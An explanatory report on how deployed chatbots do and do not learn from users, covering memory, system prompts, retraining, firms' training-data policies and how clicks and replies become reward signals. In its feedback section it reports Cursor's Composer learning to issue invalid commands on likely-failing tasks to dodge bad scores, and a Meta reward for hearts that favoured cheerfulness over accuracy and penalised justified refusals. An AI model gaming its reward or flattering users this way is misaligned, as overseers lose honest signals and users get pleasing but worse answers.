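# What Deployed Chatbots Learn from Users, and How Firms Describe It

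## What it can mean for a chatbot to learn from its users

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google all run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Firms that make chatbots often tell users that their products improve through use. For example, OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it".

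Learning from users can mean several things, with quite different consequences. A chatbot may take account of a remark for the rest of one chat, or keep a note about one customer. The firm may rewrite the instructions that go to every customer's chatbot, or it may train a new model partly on what customers wrote. The model itself changes only in the last case, because of how firms build these systems.

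### How firms train a chatbot

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing, "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first, the model predicts the missing word more or less at random. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely, and repeats this across millions of sentences. According to OpenAI, the finished model contains only the adjusted weights, not copies of those sentences.

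This first and largest stage is pre-training. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes it as months of computation over terabytes of text, potentially costing millions of dollars in electricity. The resulting model can continue a piece of writing but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

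Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order. The model first trains on example requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The firm uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The firm uses a reward model for this step because human judges could not read so many answers.

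The humans in "human feedback" don't have to be users. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI explained that its own AI trainers had held the conversations used to collect feedback. The firm selected messages the model had written, sampled alternative versions, and had the trainers rank them. A firm can do all of this without looking at any customer's chats, so readers can't tell from the term "human feedback" alone whether a model learned from its users.

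### Why the weights stay fixed while the model answers

Training changes a language model's weights, while answering uses them without changing them. Willison compares a language model to a programming function that keeps no record between calls. The model takes in text and returns a continuation, so at each new turn the software sends it the entire conversation so far. Willison also quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers running Claude load the same file, and that "the model file never changes and is immutable once loaded".

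That was in 2024. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static", with knowledge that ends at a fixed date.

A firm could in principle update the weights after every chat. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) identifies three obstacles: training requires computing infrastructure, it can damage old abilities, and each update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats those checks as the main obstacle. Benchmark reports, adversarial safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights, so after an update they no longer cover the model in service.

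The risk to old abilities is easy to demonstrate on a small scale. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on twenty invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when it gets cold. When they trained each fact by repeating a plain statement of it, the model ended up answering 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, the figure was 46 percent. When they left the weights alone and put the relevant fact into the model's input beside the question, it got 91 percent right, though under a more lenient grading rule. Firms do not retrain on one fact at a time, and their models are far larger, so the percentages will not carry over. But the experiment explains why anyone who wants a chatbot to use a particular fact tomorrow would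 rather put it in the input than in the weights.

There are exceptions in research. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights received its own graded answers, diagnosed its errors and edited its weights directly. These edits raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, but the model learned from graded test problems, not from customers.

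### Four routes from a message to a later answer

An answer therefore depends on the weights, the text that goes in with the question, and some chance in the choice of words. The system may also include a filter, a separate classifier that blocks or flags messages. One user's message can affect a later answer only if it leads to a change in at least one of these.

| Route | Who is affected | How soon | For how long | Can it be undone? |
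|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | One user, in one chat | From the next answer | Until the chat ends or outgrows the model's input limit | Yes. The user corrects it again or opens a new chat |
| Memory | One account | Usually from a later chat | Until the user deletes the note or the system revises it | Mostly. The user may have to delete several stored copies |
| Operator's change to instructions or filters | Everyone using that product | Once the operator puts it into service | Until the next edit | Yes, but only by the operator |
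| Retraining | Everyone using the new model | Weeks or months, at the next release | As long as that model stays in use, and possibly in its successors | With difficulty. The firm must retrain or return to an older model |

Suppose a user asks when the current president of the United States took office, and the chatbot gives January 20, 2021. The user replies that the right date is January 20, 2025.

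**Same conversation.** The correction is part of the text that goes into the model with every later message, so the next answer will probably use the right date. In a very long chat the correction may drop out, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A new chat doesn't include it, so the same question can produce the answer 2021 again. Willison heard from people who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train it, and calls this a waste of time.

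**Memory.** Many chatbots can store notes for an account and add them to the input of later chats. If the system saves the correction, this user may get 2025 next week as well, but it may also fail to save it or bring it up. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in 2026, factual recall in the company's internal tests was 82.8 percent, up from 67.9 percent the year before, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

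Removing a note can take more than one step. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026) describes a test in which Park, a doctoral researcher, and two co-authors used 44 cases where someone gives a value and later replaces it. Keeping the outdated note in the store but leaving it out of the model's input worked for one turn, but on the next turn the note was back in 31 cases. When they retracted the note in the store itself, it never came back.

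Memory can still amount to a good deal of learning. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such systems, had an AI agent handle 97 simulated banking requests four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for next time. Its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same agent without memory, although its weights never changed. The test was easier than real customer service because the corrections were always right and the same requests were repeated. The memory store can also serve many users at once, so in a business product of this type, one person's correction might affect how the agent responds to colleagues. A firm selling such an agent could truthfully say that the agent learns from use.

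**Operator's change.** The operator, the firm that runs the product, can write the right date into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) include a similar line, which states that Donald Trump is president and was inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president. The line benefits every user of the Claude apps at once, but not developers who build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface, because system prompt updates do not apply there (Anthropic, *System prompts*). A filter would help little with this kind of error, because it could block an answer containing the wrong date but could not supply the right one.

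**Retraining.** The correction can reach the weights only if the user's settings allow it, the firm picks that conversation out of a very large number, and a person or program turns it into training material. The firm must then train, test and release the model. The correction can be lost at any of these steps, or it can be stripped of its content along the way. If only a thumbs-down on the first answer survives, the reward model's training data shows that somebody disliked the answer but doesn't include the date 2025.

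If the correction gets through, its effect is hard to predict and hard to reverse. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which later training had left their model unable to answer any question about a fact. In the median case, the model still kept 69 percent of the extra probability that the earlier training had given to the statement of that fact. A fact can therefore leave a trace in the weights even when it is useless to the person who supplied it. Opting out afterward may not help either, because OpenAI's setting to stop training on a user's chats applies to new conversations.

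### Why the next user may see no change

The next person to ask about the inauguration starts a new chat with the same weights and system prompt. The first user's correction is in that user's conversation or in a note on their account, and the second user's chatbot receives neither. Unless the operator has acted or a retrained model has come out, the chatbot is as likely to tell the second user 2021 as it was to tell the first. This separation is partly a protection, because users are sometimes wrong or dishonest, and a chatbot that passed every correction on to everyone would pass on the false ones too.

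If the second user does get the right date, that is weak evidence that the chatbot learned it from the first. OpenAI notes that the same question can produce different answers, so the second user may have got the right one by chance. The chatbot may also have searched the web, or the firm may have retrained the model on newer text that included no users' chats.

The Claude case looks like an instance of that last possibility. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Opus 4.7 ten weeks later, and by Willison's account the newer model's prompt no longer included the line about the inauguration. Willison attributes this to the newer model's knowledge extending to January 2026. By then a great many public documents gave the date, so the model could learn it without a user's correction, and nothing in the published prompts indicates that one contributed. Anthropic still had the line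 in the prompt for Opus 4.6, whose weights have not changed, on November 9, 2026. That model's reliable knowledge extends to May 2025, four months past the inauguration, yet the reminder was still necessary. If months of news coverage did not teach the model this fact reliably, a single chat is unlikely to have done so.

When a firm says that its chatbot improves through use, anyone judging the claim needs to know which route the firm means and what evidence there is that users' messages were used that way. OpenAI's phrase "further training" points to retraining, the only route in the table that involves training. The phrase doesn't specify which conversations OpenAI uses, what it does with them, or how much of the improvement comes from them rather than from new web text, paid trainers or better methods. The evidence needed also depends on the route. A user can check a claim about memory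 by correcting a fact and seeing whether the correction carries over to a new chat. Dated copies of a system prompt can confirm that an operator changed its instructions, but not that it did so because of users. For retraining, an outsider would need an account of which user data went into which model, and preferably a comparison with a version trained without that data.

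## Which conversations a firm may train on

A firm can retrain a model on a user's message only if its own data policy allows it. That policy usually consists of a privacy policy, several help pages and the text beside the settings. Together, these define which conversations the firm may train on. Readers can use them to tell whether a conversation was off limits, but not whether the firm selected a particular permitted conversation for training.

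Firms often scatter these rules across several documents. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed six OpenAI documents to work out what the company does with chats. Two of OpenAI's pages share the title *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI explains in the help-center version that it may still train on an opted-out user's conversation if the user rates an answer in it. It left this exception out of the version on its main website dated March 13, 2026. Anyone who read only that page had reason to think that opting out covered all their conversations.

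### Accounts, defaults and switches

Whether a firm may train on a conversation depends most on the type of account, because firms promise more to businesses than to individuals. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its programming interface (API). Anthropic has a similar default for Claude for Work and its own API. Proton, which offers a rival chatbot, reports that Google needs permission to train on data from business and education accounts and from paid use of the Gemini API.

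Paying for a personal subscription doesn't bring this protection. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro fall under the consumer rules. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between free and paid plans in Google's help pages.

The protection of business chats from training also has exceptions. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an employee who rates an answer gives Anthropic permission to train on that chat. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by turning off the rating buttons.

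For personal accounts, all three firms have a training setting that is on by default and that users can turn off. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". Google's equivalent, Keep Activity, is on by default for users aged 18 or over. Anthropic asks new users for their preference when they sign up, and its privacy policy allows training on chats unless the user opts out.

Someone who turns off only ChatGPT's main training switch may still be sharing data through another setting. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the main switch applies across web and mobile devices for a signed-in user, but only in the current browser for someone who is not signed in. Voice mode has its own control, and so does the option to share extra material from a user's working environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Archiving a chat does not affect whether OpenAI may train on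 it.

Firms differ on whether they may train on data from connected services. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says that training data can include the entire conversation but not the raw content of a connected service such as Google Drive. If the user copies a passage from a Drive document into the chat, that passage counts as part of the conversation. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists training generative models among the company's uses of data from apps that a user connects to Gemini, which may include Gmail, Drive and Photos.

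For a long time, Gemini users had to give up their chat history to keep Google from training on it, because the Keep Activity setting controlled both history and training. On November 17, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google's training pipeline* that Google had separated the two. The Japanese technology site HelenTech described a rollout over several weeks, so some users may not have had the new setting right away.

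Most of these services also offer a private mode. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user's main setting allows training. But if a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the account's usual training setting applies to it.

### What a firm may use after an opt-out

OpenAI users who have opted out of training can still rate answers. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", including messages unrelated to the rated answer.

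OpenAI has another exception for its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if the user has turned the main switch off. The company says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's normal setting applies outside those sessions.

Anthropic makes exceptions for ratings and for safety. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it. If Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review, it may use the conversation to better detect violations of its rules, including by training models for its Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse. If such a model filters messages, the conversation might change which messages Anthropic blocks without changing Claude's weights.

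The safety exception may extend beyond filters, though. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms, compared two versions of Anthropic's privacy policy and found that the one effective July 8, 2026 also allows Anthropic to use flagged conversations to "advance AI safety research". An earlier version mentioned training both safety classifiers and "internal generative models" on flagged material. Users who have opted out therefore can't assume that their flagged chats will be used only to train filters.

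Google also makes an exception for feedback. Its Gemini settings do not control how it turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services, according to a Google page updated on May 5, 2026.

Suppose a user who has opted out spends half an hour discussing a medical test result with a chatbot, then asks in the same chat when the current president took office. The chatbot gives the wrong year, and the user presses thumbs-down.

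That click lets OpenAI train on the whole chat, including the test result. OpenAI still can't train on the user's other chats. The company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data but doesn't promise to remove all of it.

Rating a chat also lets Anthropic keep it for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days for someone who has opted out. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This offers some protection, but a name or a diagnosis that the user typed can still identify them. To report the wrong date without sharing the medical discussion, the user could ask the question again in a new chat and rate the answer there.

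A thumbs-down adds the conversation to the pool that Anthropic may train on, but nobody outside the firm can tell whether it actually trains on that conversation. Anthropic lists several other purposes for feedback, such as research and measuring how well its services work. It might use the conversation for one of those, or never look at it.

### Retention, deletion and human reviewers

A firm may keep a conversation that it has promised not to train on. OpenAI, for example, can hold a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept what business customers send to its most capable models for the same period, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains. This retention rule serves safety checks and doesn't by itself give Anthropic permission to train on the data. The rule affected organizations whose agreements had previously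 provided for no retention. In November, Anthropic began testing an alternative for them, described in its *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026).

Deleting a chat removes it only if the firm can still trace it to the user. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account. Google has a similar rule for chats that human reviewers have read. According to a March 2025 version of its help page, Google stores these chats separately from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original chats.

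People may read chats for several reasons, and opting out of training removes only some of them. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to see content when they investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out rules out only the last. Google has shown Gemini users a warning that "humans review some saved chats", which TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* called unusually explicit. Turning off Keep Activity does not end all human review, because reviewers can still help Google protect its service and the public.

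A review process that removes account names can still expose personal details. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but deleting it does not change models the firm has already trained. The same is true of OpenAI's opt-out. Anthropic also warns that users' rights over its training data are limited and that acting on requests is complex.

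### The rules at five firms

The table applies these steps to personal accounts. The details for Meta and Microsoft come from King and colleagues, who studied the policies in force in May 2025. Both companies may have changed their rules since. The study did not cover xAI, which makes Grok, and readers can't infer xAI's rules from the other firms' policies.

| Firm and chatbot | Date of the rules | Default | Still usable after an opt-out | Retention and deletion |
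|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Help pages, August to December 2026 | Training on | Conversations with a rated answer; Daybreak sessions | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal needs |
| Anthropic, Claude | Help page, March 16, 2026; privacy policy, July 8, 2026 | Training on unless the user opts out | Rated conversations; conversations flagged for safety review | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training; up to five years for rated conversations |
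| Google, Gemini | Privacy notice, October 13, 2026; separate training setting from November 2026 | Training on for adults | Feedback; anonymized data made from chats | 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Meta, Meta AI | May 2025 | Training on | King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| Microsoft, Copilot | May 2025 | Training on, except for signed-in users under 18 | An opt-out exists; the study lists no exceptions to it | Not kept indefinitely, according to the study's comparison |

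Even recent entries can go out of date quickly. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists another edit to Anthropic's privacy policy on September 12, 2026, which added 11 sentences and modified two. Anyone who relies on a policy should save a dated copy, since the rules that matter for a conversation are those in force when the firm collected and used it.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic's consumer rules used to be stricter than those of its main competitors. The company trained on a chat only if it had flagged the chat for safety review, the user had reported it, or the user had explicitly agreed. The exceptions for ratings and flagged chats existed before 2025, when the company changed the default for all other chats.

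In late August 2025, Anthropic announced that users of Claude Free, Pro and Max would have to decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code, its programming tool, when used from those accounts. Business, government and education products and the API kept their existing terms. Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training and kept it at 30 days for those who refused.

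The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. Resuming an old chat may have affected more data than users expected. Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as usable data, so a single new message could apparently bring months of earlier messages under the new terms.

Anthropic moved the effective date from September 28 to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, existing users had to choose whether to allow training on their conversations before they could continue using Claude. They could refuse and keep their accounts, and they could change the setting later.

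Much of the criticism concerned how Anthropic asked for permission. A press report reposted by techyes describes a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button. The permission to train on chats appeared below it in smaller print, with a switch already set to "On". Users who pressed the button without noticing the switch agreed to training. The report includes a prediction that many people would do this, but no figures on how many did.

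Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. The company argued that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected safety systems to detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. It said longer retention would support both. These are plausible reasons for wanting real conversations, but the announcement contains no estimate of how much the models or safety systems would improve.

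Others described the same change differently. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and says similar moves at other companies had already raised concerns about users' control. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. The article gives September 25 as the effective date, three days before the date in Anthropic's log. The commentator Shelly Palmer called the change a "stunning reversal" for a company that had offered a more private alternative to ChatGPT, and objected that businesses kept their protection while consumers became a source of training data.

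Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic asked users directly, and they could refuse without losing access. But the old rules already let users volunteer their data, so the new default mainly affected people who wouldn't have volunteered. The change matters for judging what Claude learned from its users because it probably gave Anthropic many more conversations to choose from.

### What the Stanford study found

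King and colleagues at Stanford University examined whether Anthropic's new default was typical. They chose six US members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links to other relevant documents, and opening an account with each chatbot to find the policies a new user would encounter.

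The researchers sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. Before publication, they updated the Anthropic results to include the company's new terms.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Business customers were typically excluded, so Palmer's point about unequal protection applied well beyond Anthropic. Important details were often missing from the main privacy policies and appeared only in product pages or FAQs. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Other firms may do this without disclosing it in the documents the researchers read, as the researchers note.

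Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats. Google trained on teenagers' data only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this because teenagers could open accounts and the policies described no separate treatment for them, which is weaker evidence than a direct statement. OpenAI has since said that a parent or guardian can manage the training setting on a linked teen account.

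The conclusion about all six companies also depends on some interpretation. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, and the study's comparison marks its default as "Not Specified". The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot that the company might review and retain users' interactions to improve its services, including its AI models. The results for Google are also inconsistent, since Google offered no clear way to opt out according to the text, but the comparison lists an opt-out as available.

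The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The sample was small, they did not read every related document, and they left out model cards, the technical summaries that some firms publish with a new model. Apart from the Anthropic update, the results describe a single month.

The researchers studied policies and had no access to training data. They argue that when a firm writes that it "may" use chats, readers should assume it does unless it explicitly rules this out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, since the user is the one harmed if it is wrong, but it is too strong for someone trying to establish what a model learned. A firm might reserve the right to use far more data than it needs, or reject most conversations as repetitive or too personal. Microsoft was more definite than most firms, stating that it uses data from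 Copilot for AI training, but Copilot users still could not tell from that statement whether any of their own conversations were included.

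## Turning clicks and replies into a training signal

When a firm is allowed to train on a conversation, it first has to split the message log into examples. Each example contains the conversation up to some point, the chatbot's next answer, and a judgment of that answer. Paid raters provide these judgments on request, but for users' chats the firm has to infer them from what users did.

Suppose again that a user asks when the president took office and the chatbot answers 2021. If the user presses thumbs-down, the firm can store the question and answer with the label "bad". If the user replies that the right date is January 20, 2025, the firm can have a model rewrite the answer using that reply, then store both versions with the new one marked as better. If the user closes the window, the firm doesn't know whether the user thought the answer was good, although it may try to guess.

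### How users show what they think of an answer

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a written comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour the firm interprets as a rating, such as rephrasing a question or keeping an edit. Researchers classify some signals differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) calls a heart emoji an implicit signal, but this report counts it as explicit because users have to press and hold a message to add one.

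Explicit ratings are scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 percent of its messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google uses internally. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6 percent. Rates were higher on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022. Its users liked about 2 percent of its messages and disliked about as many, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Even so, 69 percent of users never rated anything.

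A click shows whether the user was pleased, which is only loosely related to whether the answer was good. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot's messages. They rated 89.7 percent of the liked messages good, but also 82.5 percent of the messages that no user had rated, so a like added fairly little information. Dislikes were more informative but still unreliable, since crowdworkers rated as good 53.2 percent of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that in an earlier test with a smaller version of the bot, crowdworkers agreed with 70 percent of likes and 79 percent of dislikes. The user may still be right when the two disagree, because a crowdworker may not know what the user wanted.

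Even a sincere thumbs-up can reward a harmful response. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or making value-based decisions for them. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

Users give feedback in written replies more often than by clicking, and in a reply they can explain what went wrong. In the Google logs, a program that classified the tone of developers' messages found praise or complaint in about 8 percent of exchanges, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access. Users tried again with a clarification or criticism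 in 26.5 percent of the messages and expressed praise in 1.25 percent. The first category includes users who were clarifying their own vague requests.

Programs that classify these replies make predictable mistakes. The Google classifier often mislabeled pasted error messages as complaints, until the researchers added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. Its labels then matched human labels for 75 percent of sampled messages. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from WildChat replies, describes another problem, which is that users may complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request.

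Wordless behaviour is the most plentiful signal and usually the hardest to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two difficulties with clicks, copies and skips. First, they provide no definite negatives. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have read it and left satisfied. Second, some answers draw a reaction more readily than others, whatever their quality. For example, people have more reason to copy a block of code than a sentence of sympathy.

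Chat length is just as ambiguous. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. A firm that treated longer chats as a sign of approval would have rewarded answers that developers had to keep correcting.

Some products collect clearer signals from users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the user accepts or rejects it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). For Composer, its larger coding model, Cursor also tracks whether an edit stays in the user's code. But the company still has to decide how to score each event, and a small gap in the rules can make the signal misleading. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and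 colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Researchers have also tried recording more of what users do. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers reading chatbots' answers. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. The workers had their webcams on, which few chatbot users would accept.

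| Signal | How common | How clear | How a firm can misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6 percent of exchanges in Google's coding assistant; about 2 percent each way on BlenderBot 3 | Clear direction, usually no reason | Takes approval for accuracy |
| Heart emoji | About 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages | Clearly positive, with no negative counterpart | Takes a friendly goodbye for a good answer |
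| Critical or clarifying reply | Up to about a quarter of user messages, depending on the definition | Often states what was wrong | Takes a new request or a pasted error for a complaint |
| Copying an answer or keeping an edit | The product can log it every time | Fairly clear when it happens, unclear when it doesn't | Takes silence for rejection |
| Continuing or ending the chat | Every conversation | Unclear | Takes frustration for interest |

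### From verdicts to a reward model

A reward model learns from this feedback by minimizing a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is far from what people did. The right loss depends on whether the firm knows which of two answers people preferred or only how they reacted to a single answer.

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians. The reward model gives every answer a score, r. It then turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

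P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal. If people did prefer A, the loss is:

loss = −log P(A beats B)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. If people chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If they chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores more strongly in the other direction. The prediction and loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would change nothing, and a score of 2 means little on its own.

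A thumbs-up on one answer offers no rival to compare it with. The firm can instead train the model to predict the reaction itself, using a binary loss (binary cross-entropy). Let p be the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, and let y be 1 if the answer got one and 0 if it didn't:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Only half of the formula applies to any one answer. If the model predicts a 10 percent chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 2.30 when the user gives one and 0.11 when they don't.

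Single reactions are harder to learn from than comparisons. When people compare two answers to the same request, their preference can't be due to the request. A user who reacts well to a single answer may have been in a good mood, or may have been reacting to something earlier in the chat. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers from Anthropic, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest with the binary loss. It was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

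That result is encouraging for firms, but the test had more reliable labels than real use provides. Each "bad" label came from somebody who had compared two answers and rejected one, whereas nearly every 0 in a log of heart emojis comes from a user who did nothing, which doesn't show that they disliked the answer.

### Meta's love-reaction study

Han and colleagues give one of the most detailed public accounts of a firm training a chatbot on its users' reactions. They worked with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and chose the heart, or love reaction, partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on a new user's first day, the odds that the user was still active one to two weeks later were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy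 a chatbot may both use more hearts and return more often.

The researchers built a training set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label for whether the answer got a heart. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10 percent, or 100,000. Collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million messages, which is more traffic than most firms have. Meta would have left about 99 percent of those messages out of the training set.

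The researchers trained a reward model on this set, named P[Love], to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had compared in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the firm compares their behaviour with everyone else's. P[Love] scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, the correlation between the average score and the change in how often users gave hearts in the live tests was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

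Ten versions is a small sample, and a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates were right. The later baseline model had an average predicted chance of 2.2 percent, about 22 times the live rate, as you'd expect after training on data with so many extra hearts. P[Love] was useful for ranking versions, but none of the ten had been trained directly on its score, so the test couldn't show what would happen when a chatbot was.

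In the next experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using rewards for helpfulness, safety and love. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
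| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7 percent | +28 percent |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4 percent | 12.8 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9 percent | 13.8 percent | 14.6 percent |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent |

The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. A 28 percent increase raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 percent, or 280 more hearts per million messages. For the moderate version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from an increase of under 1 percent to one of almost 19 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one user can add many hearts.

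Helpfulness fell as the weight on love rose. The researchers describe the losses as 4 and 16 percent, but percentages are a poor measure here because the helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so only differences between its scores have meaning. A gap of 0.25 between two answers to the same request implies that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a noticeable loss but a smaller one than 16 percent suggests. Safety also got slightly worse in both versions, by about the same amount. The paper's opening list of results says hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Its measurements don't support that, although the paper later discusses the trade-off openly.

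The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, so training on it could do little for accuracy. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out these cases helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

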